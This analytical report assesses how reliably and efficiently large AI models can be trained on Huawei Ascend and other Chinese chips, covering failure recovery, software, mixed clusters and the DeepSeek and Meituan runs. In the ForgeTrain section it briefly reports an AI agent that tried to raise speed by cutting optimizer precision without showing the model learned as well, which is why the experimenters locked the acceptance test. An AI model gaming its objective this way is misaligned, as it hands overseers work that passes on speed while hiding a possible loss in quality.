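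Meta's solution was to stop only part of the cluster when a chip fails. The chips hold several copies of the model, and only the copy that uses the failed chip goes offline while the others keep training. The repaired copy fetches the current parameters from a healthy one and contributes a correction of zero for one step, after which all the copies match again. This cut the stop to 3 minutes and raised productive time to 80%. Meta tested the effect on the model's quality with only 256 chips and found it was small.

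Experience and software can matter more than the number of chips. In 2022, Meta trained OPT-175B on about 1,000 Nvidia A100s, and failures took up 56% of the training time, according to a finding cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026). Four years after that run, Meta's job on 32,000 chips was productive 95% to 97% of the time.

New hardware can put a team back near the start of that learning process. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a platform that ran training jobs on about 2,000 accelerators of a new type. In March 2025, when operators handled every failure by hand, a job took an average of 2.5 hours to resume. By July, automatic detection and recovery had reduced this to under 10 minutes. A 10,000-chip cluster with Meta's failure rate would lose about a third of its time with the slower recovery and about 5% with the faster one.

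Cunningham assumed that large Ascend runs are productive 40% to 75% of the time. On 50,000 chips with Meta's failure rate, 75% would mean losing 25 minutes to each interruption, and 40% would mean losing an hour. An hour is a lot for an experienced team but plausible in the first months on a new chip.

### Optical modules and large domains

Huawei joins many weaker chips together, which adds parts that can fail. These include optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back using lasers that wear out. The CloudMatrix has 18 modules per chip, so a cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910Cs built the same way would have 180,000.

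*MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link between a chip and its switch lasts five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips will have its first failure in under half an hour. Five years is 43,800 hours, which divided by 100,000 links gives 26 minutes. By the same reasoning, if every module failure stopped training, Huawei's cluster, which has 180,000 modules, would stop about once a day even with modules that lasted 493 years on average. Huawei therefore needs spare paths so that data can go around a broken module.

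Network parts have caused few of the interruptions on Nvidia clusters. In Meta's job, switches and cables caused 5% of interruptions, while faults in high-bandwidth memory caused 23%. But Nvidia's machines use copper for their fastest links, so Meta's experience is a poor guide to network failures in Huawei's CloudMatrix. Epoch AI expects Huawei's larger domains to fail more often than a 72-chip rack because they need more switches, ports and optical modules. Huawei's newest system has far fewer optical units, which should reduce failures.

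Large domains can also make each failure idle more chips. If a developer splits every layer of a model over 64 chips, one broken chip leaves the other 63 idle. With 0.1% of a cluster's chips broken, about 6% of the cluster can be idle. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) simulated an H100 cluster in which hardware took three to five days to replace, and found that more than 0.1% of the chips were out of service 81% of the time. A developer can reduce the number of idled chips by splitting layers over fewer chips or keeping spares in each domain, though spares reduce the number of chips doing useful work.

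Some parts slow down instead of failing. One overheated chip that runs 20% slower can delay every step for the whole cluster. Because the run continues, the slowdown appears as lower MFU rather than as lost time. According to *MCCL*, it can last for thousands of steps.

### Silent errors

A faulty chip can also keep running at full speed and produce wrong numbers. Because the chips add their corrections together at each step, one wrong result can spread to every copy of the model. If the operators notice the error six hours later, they have to go back to a version saved before it and repeat six hours of work, whereas an ordinary failure makes them repeat an average of 15 minutes.

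Such errors are rare but hard to trace. In one training job at Meta, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. Numerical errors caused 37 of the job's 678 interruptions. All 37 were traced to seven machines, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines, and Nvidia's own diagnostic tool caught only 70% of silent errors in ByteDance's clusters.

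Both companies look for these faults by running identical calculations on different machines and comparing the results. This works only if the software gives exactly the same answer each time. Many fast programs don't, because they add numbers in whatever order they arrive, and rounding then makes the totals differ slightly. Any company that trains on Ascends needs software with a mode that gives repeatable results to use this method.

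### Records from Chinese clusters

ByteDance provides the best evidence on large Nvidia clusters run by a Chinese company. Wan and colleagues describe two pre-training jobs on 9,600 Hopper chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so they weren't H20s. The first job trained a dense model for three months and had 175 incidents, or about one every 12 hours. The second trained a mixture-of-experts model for one month and had 125, or about one every 6 hours.

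These counts include stops that engineers made on purpose to change the code or data, 20 in the first job and 31 in the second. Without them, the first job had an incident every 14 hours and the second every 8 hours. At Meta's rate, a job on 9,600 chips would stop every 8.7 hours, so ByteDance's chips seem to have been at least roughly as reliable as Meta's.

Productive time reached up to 97%, and was somewhat lower for the mixture-of-experts model. ByteDance achieved this mainly by recovering quickly:

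- Software checks each machine every few seconds. It can find a lost chip in about 10 seconds, whereas waiting for the training program to give up takes about 10 minutes.
- If the exact fault is hard to find, the system removes a whole group of suspect machines and leaves the diagnosis for later.
- Spare machines stand ready with the software already loaded. In tests with 1,024 machines, four spares were enough for 99% of cases.
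- Each machine copies its part of the model into another machine's memory after every step, which costs less than 1% of training speed and leaves almost no work to repeat.

The deliberate stops let engineers install faster code as the runs went on, which raised MFU by 25% for the dense model and 58% for the mixture-of-experts model. Each change took about a minute. A run with slightly less productive time can therefore deliver more training overall.

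According to *FFTrainer*, ByteDance's older MegaScale system took 1,000 seconds to set up connections among 2,048 chips. Meta now needs 17 seconds for eight times as many chips.

There is much less public data on Ascend clusters. *SLAI T-Rex* reports that the Shenzhen institute's team trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 800 steps on eight Ascend machines without a skipped step or an invalid number. This is good evidence that the software works, but it doesn't test reliability at scale, because eight machines with Meta's failure rate would average 54 days between interruptions. Meituan reports that its much larger LongCat run needed no rollbacks, but a run without rollbacks can still stop often for broken hardware.

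Huawei's cloud division has described how it recovers from chip failures when running finished models, but not when training them. According to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), it first restarted a whole group of chips whenever one failed, and later found a way to continue with the remaining chips. Recovery is harder in training because the remaining chips need a complete and matching copy of the model's state.

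### Improvements without a starting point

Huawei says it has reduced daily failures by 70% and improved utilization by a factor of 1.5, but it doesn't give the original level of either. If a cluster had ten failures a day and lost 25 minutes to each, a 70% reduction would cut lost time from 17% of the day to 5%. If it had two failures a day, lost time would fall from 3.5% to 1%, which would hardly matter. Judging a failure rate also requires knowing the number of chips, because three failures a day would be poor for 1,000 chips and excellent for 50,000.

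The claim about utilization has the same problem. An increase from 20% to 30% would bring a cluster to an ordinary level, but an increase from 35% to 52% would be exceptional for a large mixture-of-experts model. If Huawei counts stopped time as unused capacity, the two claims overlap, and an estimate that applied both would count the drop in failures twice. Neither figure can be used in an estimate until Huawei publishes the number of chips, the failures per day and the MFU before and after.

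### Repairing smuggled chips

Owners of smuggled Nvidia chips can't count on Nvidia for repairs, replacement parts or help with difficult faults. *ReviveMoE* cites IBM's experience that 2% to 5% of hardware failed each month and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor.

If half the failures needed the maker to repair them, a cluster of 1,000 smuggled machines would permanently lose 10 to 25 machines a month. It would have lost 3% to 7% of its machines after a three-month run and about 21% to 46% after two years. Independent repairers and parts from dead machines would reduce the loss, but an estimate of China's fleet should still count fewer working smuggled chips than China has imported, especially among the older ones.

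### What CANN has to supply

CANN, Huawei's software for programming Ascends, affects both MFU and productive time. A developer needs four things from it:

| CANN has to provide | Purpose | Effect of a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Small programs for single operations, such as attention | Lower MFU, or months of work to write better ones |
| A compiler | Turns general code into instructions for the chip | Lower MFU unless engineers write the code by hand |
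| A communication library | Moves data between chips | Waiting, which lowers MFU, and hangs or slow restarts, which lose time |
| Numerical agreement | Matches the results of trusted software, apart from small rounding differences | Worse models, failed runs and long searches for the cause |

The Shenzhen team's tests give an idea of how much a weak compiler can slow a chip down. Some of the team's kernels came from code in Triton, a language that lets programmers avoid most details of a chip. When the team rewrote a common operation called RMS normalization in AscendC, Huawei's own lower-level language, the time for one call on the same chip fell from 2,307 to 309 microseconds, making it more than seven times faster. One reason was that the Triton version had divided the work into 4,096 pieces, while the new one used 48 larger ones.

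Missing kernels have a similar effect. When no single kernel exists for an operation, the software runs many small ones instead, and each has to read its data from memory and write its results back. The team replaced one such chain in DeepSeek-V4 with a single kernel that ran 8.9 times as fast.

Problems with numerical agreement are the hardest to see. If a model trains slightly worse on Ascends than on Nvidia chips, the cause could be a faulty kernel, a different rounding method or chance. Engineers may have to compare the two systems one operation at a time. This may delay training by weeks, and the delay does not appear in figures for MFU or productive time. Huawei's engineers do not always solve such software problems, even when they visit the customer. DeepSeek abandoned its attempt to train R2 on Ascends despite such a visit.

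### Open code and the Ascend 950

Huawei has made the code of many CANN components public. Epoch AI adds that the company is connecting Ascends to widely used tools, including PyTorch and Triton, and has committed tens of thousands of chips to outside developers. With the code open, developers can fix a slow kernel themselves instead of waiting for Huawei, but they need to know how, and far more programmers know CUDA than CANN.

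The Ascend 950 should be easier to program than earlier Ascends, on which one instruction acts on a whole row of numbers at once, a method called SIMD. SIMD uses silicon efficiently but is awkward for irregular tasks such as fetching scattered tokens for sparse attention. The 950 also supports SIMT, in which many small threads run the same program on their own data. CUDA uses this model, so programmers should be able to adapt Nvidia code with fewer changes. Huawei gave up chip area for SIMT even while making the logic dies smaller, which suggests it considers programming a serious weakness.

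Fast code will still need tuning for the Ascend 950, because the best kernels for both Nvidia and Ascend chips depend on the exact sizes and timing of the hardware. Developers may therefore have to revise much of the work they have put into the 910B and 910C.

### Whether heavy use will improve CANN

Epoch AI argues that CANN could improve quickly if Chinese developers depend on it. CUDA became good partly because leading AI companies pushed Nvidia's chips to their limits and reported what went wrong. Chinese developers have a strong reason to do the same for Huawei, since they are short of computing power. They also publish many of their models, so they may be more willing than US companies to show Huawei how those models work.

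The Shenzhen team nearly tripled the training speed of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the 910C, which shows how much a group outside Huawei can speed up training. But other developers benefit only when such improvements become part of the standard software. Many are specific to one model and one chip, so the next model may again train slowly at first.

Developers will also improve the parts of CANN they use most. DeepSeek and others use many of their Ascends to serve users. This exposes problems in generating text but does little to test how 50,000 chips exchange gradients or how a three-month training run recovers from failures. CANN could therefore become good at inference several years before it is good at large-scale training.

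Epoch AI thinks the process has barely begun. It puts CANN years behind CUDA and notes that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can. A rising MFU for new models on Huawei's standard software, without a special team doing the tuning, would be better evidence of progress.

### Training code written by AI

AI systems can now do some of the work on Huawei's software that there aren't enough people to do. AuraKernel, the Shenzhen team's agent, made 14 kernels 2.06 times as fast on average, and one of them 11.9 times as fast. The gains were smaller on the operations that take the most time. The backward pass of sparse attention takes about 17% of calculation time. AuraKernel made it at most 1.24 times as fast, which cuts total calculation time by only about 3%.

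In September 2026, He and colleagues went further with ForgeTrain, the system behind the AI-written training programs described earlier. Its agents work in two stages:

1. They copy the behavior of an existing program exactly. For a model with 130 million parameters on Ascends, 365 sets of intermediate numbers had to match to the last bit.
2. They may then reorganize the calculation to make it faster, provided the model still learns equally well. An automatic test accepts or rejects each change after a real training run, and the agents can't edit the test.

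The strict test was necessary. In an experiment without these controls, run on Nvidia chips, an agent tried to gain speed by cutting the precision of the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the parameters, from 32 bits to 16, without showing that the model would learn just as well.

On two Ascend 910s, the AI-written program raised MFU from 23.0% to 30.6% for the 130-million-parameter model. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the gain was 15% on two chips and 10% on 32. A 10% gain on a cluster of 10,000 chips would equal adding 1,000 chips. He and colleagues caution that they could not confirm whether Huawei's standard software counts FLOPs the same way for the larger model, so the exact gain is uncertain.

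Both programs also trained usable 1-billion-parameter models. After 48,000 steps on Ascends, the final error was 1.3227 with one program and 1.3226 with the other. The model from the AI-written program did better on four of eight benchmarks and worse on the other four. These results are good evidence that the new code matches Huawei's software. They don't show that either matches Nvidia's, because both programs ran on Ascends.

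Chinese developers may not need US models for this work. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, wrote a version of the smaller program that reached an MFU of 24.9%. The agents could also replace months of an engineer's time. In a similar project on Nvidia chips, they overtook the standard software in about ten hours and finished two to three days later.

The Ascend models were small enough for each chip to hold a complete copy, so the chips exchanged little except gradients. The agents did not have to place experts on different chips, divide layers into groups or keep thousands of machines running. They did build a program for a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, but only on eight Nvidia chips. A frontier run on Ascends would require all of this at once, at a scale where ForgeTrain has not been tested.

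AI agents should make kernels and other self-contained code much easier to write, because they can test each change in minutes on a few chips. But many problems with networks and recovery appear only when thousands of chips run together for weeks. Finding those problems takes time on a large cluster, which Chinese developers can least spare.

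## Other Chinese chips, and mixing chips in one run

Developers have published much less about training on other Chinese chips than about training on Huawei's Ascends. Results exist for chips from Baidu's Kunlunxin, Alibaba's T-Head, and the independent companies Moore Threads and MetaX. There seems to be no public report of training on Cambricon or Hygon chips that gives the model, the number of chips and the training speed.

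### Results from four makers

Baidu has described the largest of these runs. *Qianfan-VL* (2025) reports that the company's cloud division used more than 5,000 Kunlun P800 chips to train models that read both images and text, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. If the largest model went through all 2.98 trillion tokens of the two main stages, the six-FLOP rule gives about 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, over a third of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Baidu started from models Meta and Alibaba had already trained, so it skipped the early phase of pre-training. But each token took the same arithmetic as in training from scratch, so the run was a serious test of the chips.

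Baidu says scaling efficiency was above 90%, but it doesn't give the MFU, the length of the run or the size of the smaller cluster it used for comparison. A cluster can scale almost perfectly and still be slow if each chip is slow. The P800 does have the separate communication hardware that DeepSeek's engineers wanted from future chips.

The Moore Threads result is better evidence of correct training than of speed. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model for robots, with one version trained on 1,024 Moore Threads chips and another on 512 Nvidia chips. The final training error differed by no more than 0.62%, and both versions averaged 75.82 on five tests of spatial reasoning. The two runs used slightly different training settings, so the chips may not explain the whole gap in error. The paper doesn't give training times, so the chip counts don't show how the two makers'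 chips compare in speed.

Only the MetaX result includes an MFU. *SpikingBrain* (2025) reports 23.4% for a 7-billion-parameter model on MetaX's C550, compared with 25.8% on Nvidia's A800. Each C550 processed 1,558 tokens per second, or about 65 trillion FLOP/s by the six-FLOP rule. That is roughly four-fifths of the rate implied by the A800's MFU, and a fifth of the rate DeepSeek got from an H800. The test ran eight copies of the model, each apparently on four chips, so it is weak evidence of how the C550 would perform in large networks. Training also ran for more than two weeks without an interruption. If that run also used 32 chips, a cluster of that size with Meta's failure rate would average more than two months between interruptions, so two weeks without one is weak evidence of reliability.

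T-Head's chip has been used for much smaller training jobs. *Piccolo* (2026) describes 647 attempts to train a 27-billion-parameter model on Zhenwu 810E chips, which together took about 6,300 chip-hours, an average of less than ten per attempt. At the chip's full BF16 speed, which the paper takes to be 123 trillion FLOP/s, those chip-hours would provide 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. The 810E's rated speed is also slightly lower than that of Nvidia's H20.

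| Chip | Model | Number of chips | MFU, % | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunlunxin P800 | Up to 70 billion parameters | Over 5,000 | Not given | Baidu, the maker's parent company |
| Moore Threads | 8 billion parameters | 1,024 | Not given | The model's developers |
| MetaX C550 | 7 billion parameters | Probably 32 in the speed test | 23.4 | The model's developers |
| T-Head Zhenwu 810E | 27 billion parameters | Not given | Not given | The model's developers |

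### Why the slowest chips set the pace

A company with several kinds of chips can give each kind its own job. Combining them in one pre-training run is harder, because every step has to wait for the last chip to finish.

Suppose a lab has 4,000 fast chips that each deliver 300 trillion FLOP/s and 4,000 slow ones that each deliver 100 trillion. Each training step processes 20 million tokens through a model with 40 billion active parameters, which takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The fast chips alone would finish a step in 4 seconds.

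If the lab adds the slow chips and gives every chip the same amount of text, the fast chips finish in 2 seconds and then wait 4 more for the slow ones. The step takes 6 seconds, so the lab would do better without the slow chips. If each fast chip instead gets three times as much text as a slow one, both kinds finish in 3 seconds.

The lab can also divide the model's layers between the fast and slow chips. If the model has 60 layers, the fast chips take 45 and the slow ones 15. While the slow chips work on one batch of text, the fast chips work on the next. Apart from some idle time at the start and end, the step again takes 3 seconds. But the fast chips may not have enough memory for 45 layers. If they can hold only 36, the slow chips have to take the other 24, and the step takes 4.8 seconds.

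| Arrangement | Fast chips busy, seconds | Slow chips busy, seconds | Step time, seconds | Speed relative to fast chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast chips alone | 4.0 | – | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Equal shares of text | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.67 |
| Text matched to speed | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.33 |
| 45 layers on fast chips, 15 on slow | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.33 |
| 36 layers on fast chips, 24 on slow | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.83 |

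These times leave out communication. The slow chips save at most 1 second per step, so they are worth adding only if the extra communication takes less time than that.

A bad split also lowers the MFU. *HETHUB* (2024), which describes an early system for mixed clusters, calculates MFU from the average rating of all the chips. If both kinds of chip in the example reach 40% of their ratings while busy, the cluster's MFU is 40% with a perfect split but only 20% with equal shares of text.

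### Libraries and rounding

When different makers' chips train on different text, they have to add their gradients together at the end of each step. Each maker's communication library normally works only with its own chips. General libraries such as Gloo work with all of them, but they copy the data through the host processor's memory. *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that these copies took more than 3.8 times as long as copies within the chips' own memory.

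Machines from different makers can share the same kind of scale-out network, so their library sends data over it directly from one maker's chip to another's and leaves the addition to each maker's software. It moved data 17 to 19 times as fast as Gloo. Training steps were only 9.1% faster for a 3-billion-parameter model and 16.9% faster for an 8-billion-parameter one, because most of the time went into arithmetic.

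Dividing the model by layers mostly avoids the problem. All the chips that hold a given layer can come from one maker, so they can combine their gradients with that maker's library. Only the data for each token has to pass between chips from different makers, which takes little bandwidth.

Different chips also round numbers differently. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256. A chip that adds 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right and rounds each time gets 256, while a chip that adds 1 + 1 first gets 258. Chips usually keep more digits while adding, which makes these differences smaller, but the differences can build up over a long run. If two makers' chips hold copies of the same layer and each calculates its own updates, the copies can drift apart even when both receive the same gradients.

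If some chips in a run lack FP8, the lab also has to choose between training everything in BF16, which wastes some of the faster chips' speed, and using different formats in different parts of the run.

### H2 and other mixed clusters

The best evidence that mixing can work comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2*, trained a dense 100-billion-parameter model on up to four kinds of chip, which they don't name. Their system builds on DeepLink, a software project that gives different makers' chips a common programming interface. They first trained on 256 chips of each kind separately:

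| Chip | Memory, GB | Rated 16-bit speed, relative to an A100 | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 136.9 |
| B | 64 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 143.7 |
| C | 32 | Below 0.5 | 46.2 |
| D | 32 | 1.5 to 2.0 | 99.5 |

Chip D has the highest rated speed but trained more slowly than A or B. Its MFU was only about 10% to 13% by the six-FLOP rule. It had so little memory that the team had to keep some of the training data on the host and split each layer across eight chips. A lab that divided the work according to rated speed would therefore give Chip D far too much.

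Tang and colleagues then combined the chips by dividing the model's layers among them. They compared the speed of each mixed cluster with the sum of the separate speeds:

| Mixed cluster | Tokens per step, millions | Combined speed, % of the separate speeds added together |
|---|---|---|
| 768 chips: A, B and C | 6 | 109 |
| 768 chips: A, B and C | 2 | 90 |
| 1,024 chips: A, B, C and D | 8 | 104 |
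| 1,024 chips: A, B, C and D | 2 | 77 |

A combined speed above 100% is possible because the chips have different strengths. The early layers need the most memory, since their intermediate results must be stored longest before the backward pass uses them. Chip A has plenty of memory, so it ran those layers. In another test, this split meant Chip B no longer had to recompute intermediate results, as it did when training alone.

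The lower figures come from runs that used 2 million tokens per step, the same as the separate runs. When more chips share those tokens, each one spends more of its time waiting. Large pre-training runs can avoid much of this loss because they use many more tokens per step, about 63 million for DeepSeek-V3.

On 1,408 chips of types A and B, giving every chip group the same number of layers made each step 26% longer. Sending data through the host's memory instead of directly made each step 10% longer.

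The clusters were still small by frontier standards. At their best, the 1,024 chips delivered about 6.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about the same as 200 of DeepSeek's H800s. The numerical test was also short, at 300 steps with a 20-billion-parameter model. The training error on each kind of chip differed from an A100's by an average of 0.4% to 1.2%, below the 1.5% limit that Tang and colleagues set, but 300 steps are too few to tell whether such small differences would matter after several months of training.

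Smaller experiments had mixed results. In *MemX*, Meng, Sun and Zhu (2026) tried to train a 32-layer model on two makers' chips, with specifications matching Biren's BR104P and Huawei's Ascend 910B. When they split the layers 21 to 11 by measured speed, the Biren-like chip ran out of memory. An 8-to-24 split fit the memory, but the pair reached only 55 trillion FLOP/s, less than either chip reached alone (70 and 86 trillion). Those separate speeds don't fit the 21-to-11 ratio, so the exact loss is uncertain, but the cause is the same as in the last row of the earlier example.

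In Meng and colleagues' system, only the chips that are short of memory recompute intermediate results. The team tested the system on 20 chips and simulated larger clusters.

*Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) reports a better result, up to 98% of the throughput of an all-Nvidia system, but for models with only 7 to 8 billion parameters.

FlagScale, a training framework from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also supports chips from many makers. The RoboBrain team used it for its Moore Threads run. That cluster contained only Moore Threads chips, so the result shows that FlagScale can move a training program to new hardware, which is easier than training on several kinds of chip at once.

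### Ant Group's Ling models

Ant Group, a financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, trained a much larger model, Ling-Plus, which has 290 billion parameters, 28.8 billion of them active. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) says that Ant pre-trained it on 9 trillion tokens using five kinds of chip. By the six-FLOP rule, that took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about half as many as DeepSeek-V3.

Ant doesn't name the chips, but their specifications suggest what they are:

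| Device | BF16 speed, trillion FLOP/s | Memory, GB | Price per hour, yuan | Price per hour for each 100 trillion FLOP/s, yuan | Likely chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 | 7 | 1.9 | Ascend 910B |
| B | 120 | 96 | 4.5 | 3.8 | T-Head Zhenwu 810E |
| C | 312 | 80 | 10 | 3.2 | Nvidia A100 or A800 |
| D | 989 | 80 | 27.5 | 2.8 | Nvidia H100 or H800 |
| E | 147 | 96 | 5.64 | 3.8 | Nvidia H20 |

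Training on 1 trillion tokens cost about 6.35 million yuan with Device D and 5.08 million with cheaper hardware, a saving of 20%. Ant doesn't name the cheaper device. Device A is the most likely, because it is the only one that costs less than D for the same rated speed.

If the cost covers only chip rental, these prices also imply how fast the chips trained. Device D would have needed about 231,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 208 trillion FLOP/s per chip at an MFU of 21%. Device A would have needed 726,000 chip-hours, or 66 trillion FLOP/s per chip at an MFU of 18%, so matching one Device D would take 3.1 of Device A. Device A's speed is plausible for a 910B, since Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE run reached 56 trillion by the same rule. Device D did much worse than DeepSeek's H800s, so part of Ant's saving may be due to its inefficient use of Nvidia chips in the comparison.

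Ant describes training Ling on five kinds of chip by moving the work from one kind to another. This lets a company use whatever chips are free, but it doesn't make different kinds work together on the same training step.

Even moving the run was difficult. Ant checked that basic operations gave matching results on the new chips, but the training error still followed a different path after the move. Engineers had to compare whole parts of the model and correct errors in how the software split layers, exchanged data and trained the router, the part of the model that sends tokens to experts. In the end, the versions of Ling-Plus for Devices A and D scored almost the same on most benchmarks.

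Ant also developed a training method, similar to DiLoCo, that could suit mixed clusters. Groups of chips can synchronize after a set time instead of a set number of steps, so faster chips do more steps. Ant estimates the method could make training up to 66% faster when some machines are slow. Ant doesn't report using it to join different makers' chips in the Ling-Plus run.

### Whether mixing makes the largest run larger

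Tang and colleagues showed that mixing different kinds of chips can allow a larger training run. Their 1,024 mixed chips trained about three times as fast as the best single group of 256. But the four groups were the same size, which made mixing unusually useful, since the other chips add little when one kind dominates. The team's largest cluster had 2,048 of Chip B and 384 of Chip A. Based on the speed of each kind when training separately, the Chip As would add only 18% to the speed of the Chip Bs.

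A lab with 10,000 H800s and 5,000 Ascend 910Cs would face a similar choice. If a 910C delivers 0.3 to 0.7 times as much as an H800, adding all 5,000 would make the run 15% to 35% faster at best. If mixing made the whole cluster 15% less efficient, the gain would disappear at the low end and shrink to 15% at the high end. The lab would also have to maintain two sets of software, and a failure in either group could stop the run. It could avoid these problems by using the 910Cs to run experiments or generate text.

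For now, mixing chips therefore adds more to the number of smaller runs than to the size of the largest run. An estimate of China's largest possible run should count one kind of chip at one site, unless the owner has shown it can combine several.

A successful training run on at least 10,000 chips from two makers would justify adding together the different chips that one company owns at the same site. Each maker's chips would need to supply a substantial share of the throughput. For several weeks, the cluster would need to average at least 90% of the combined speed that the two kinds of chip reach when run separately, counting time lost to failures. The resulting model would also need to be as good as one trained on a single kind of chip.

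## Large training runs on Chinese chips

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips and gave up. Accounts differ on whether Huawei's chips helped to train DeepSeek's next flagship model, V4. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0, which is about as large as V4, on Chinese chips alone. These runs are the closest thing to a test of whether Huang or ChinaTalk is right.

### DeepSeek's R2

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model, on Ascends but had run into persistent technical problems. Huawei's visiting engineers couldn't fix them, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working with Huawei on inference.

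The reporting leaves out which Ascend chip DeepSeek used, how many it had and what went wrong. It also doesn't specify what kind of training failed. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3, so work on R2 could have meant pre-training a new base model or only doing more reinforcement learning.

If slow links between chips caused the failure, it supports ChinaTalk's view, and extra chips would not have helped. Missing kernels, or kernels that gave wrong numbers, would fit Epoch AI's view that the software was to blame, and engineers could fix those with time. The number format may also have contributed. DeepSeek had tuned its training code to Nvidia's chips and to the FP8 format, which Ascend chips did not support in 2025, so it would have had to rewrite much of that code.

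DeepSeek may have had too little time. 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026) reports that Huawei assigned several hundred people to help iFlytek, a speech and language company that began training on Ascends in 2023. At the project's peak, more than a thousand engineers were working at iFlytek's headquarters. Meituan also started in 2023. If DeepSeek began after releasing R1 in January 2025, it had seven months at most. R2 is good evidence that moving a leading lab's training to Ascends was slow and risky in 2025, but we can learn little from it about what the chips can do after years of preparation.

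### What "training" means for V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026, and said it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support V4. According to Cunningham, Huawei did not specify a stage, but Reuters later reported that Ascends were used for some of the training. Other accounts differ. Shen (2026) writes in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* that V4-Pro relied on Chinese chips only for inference, and 数智前线 cites media reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia's chips.

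"Some of the training" could refer to a small or large share of the total compute. The table shows how much arithmetic different stages would take for V4-Pro, which has about 49 billion active parameters. The token counts are illustrative.

| Stage | Tokens | FLOPs | Compared with pre-training, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 100 billion | 2.9 × 10²² | 0.3 |
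| Generating rollouts | 1 trillion | 9.8 × 10²² | 1 |
| Updating the model on those rollouts | 1 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 3 |

Reuters would be right if Ascends had done only the fine-tuning, and the accounts that credit Nvidia would still be nearly right.

The timing also makes pre-training on Ascends unlikely. Huawei released the 950 in 2026, too late for most of V4's pre-training, since V4 came out in April. That leaves the 910B and 910C, which lack FP8. DeepSeek most likely pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips and used Ascends for part of the post-training, if it used them for training at all. A Shenzhen institute later post-trained V4 on Ascends (*SLAI T-Rex*), but that isn't evidence of how DeepSeek trained it.

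V4 is therefore weak evidence for either side. It does suggest that DeepSeek still preferred Nvidia a year after the trouble with R2, since the company probably chose Nvidia chips for the most important part.

### What Meituan says about LongCat-2.0

Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on June 30, 2026. It uses an average of about 48 billion parameters per token. The number ranges from 33 billion to 56 billion because the model sends easy tokens, such as punctuation, to experts that return them unchanged. *LongCat-2.0*, Meituan's model card, reports that the model was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens and that training and deployment took place entirely on "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work.

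Meituan says it pre-trained its 1.6T-parameter model on more than 50,000 chips in just over a month, but no outsider has checked the count. 数智前线 quotes the claim from Meituan's own introduction to the model, and Reuters' *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* traces the 50,000 figure to a statement on the LongCat team's official WeChat account. Both contradict xyzlabs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, which says that Meituan never officially gave a total and that the figure came from the Chinese press.

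Meituan hasn't named the chipmaker, but it is almost certainly Huawei. Shen reports that Meituan, in a company post, credited the Huawei Collective Communication Library, Huawei's software for moving data between chips, with making the training more stable. 数智前线 says it has learned that the cluster consisted of Huawei's Ascend chips and that Meituan is one of Huawei's largest internet customers for them.

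Which Ascend model Meituan used is harder to establish. Meituan said that each accelerator had less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes. Cunningham concludes that it was the 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, and not the 910C, which has 128. However, software treats each of the 910C's two dies as a separate device with 64 gigabytes, so Meituan may have used the 910C and reported the memory of each die.

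The cluster's layout suggests that the chips are 910Cs. Meituan grouped its machines, which have eight chips each, into superpods of up to 48 machines. A full superpod therefore has 384 chips, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which uses 910Cs. If Meituan also counted dies in its total, "50,000 chips" would mean 25,000 910Cs. The Ascend 950 is the least likely candidate because every known version has more than 80 gigabytes of memory.

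### Fitting the model into small memories

At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training a model of 1.6 trillion parameters takes about 26 terabytes of memory, before counting any intermediate results. That would fill 400 devices of 64 gigabytes each. Meituan therefore had to spread the model widely, and it divided the work in six ways at once. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's engineering notes, lists them:

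| What Meituan divided | How |
|---|---|
| Data | Groups of chips with their own copies of the model train on different text |
| Groups of layers | Different chips hold consecutive parts of the model |
| Single layers | Several chips share the matrices of one layer |
| Experts | Different chips hold different experts |
| Long texts | Several chips each take a stretch of the same text |
| The embedding table | Several chips each hold part of a large lookup table |

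LongCat-2.0 has an unusual component, a table of 135 billion parameters that stores information about short sequences of up to five tokens. Looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic, so the table adds knowledge to the model without slowing weak chips much. But it takes up about 270 gigabytes of memory in BF16, more than four 64-gigabyte devices can hold.

Meituan split each of its longest texts, which were a million tokens long, among more than 512 devices, so each device handled about 2,000 tokens or fewer.

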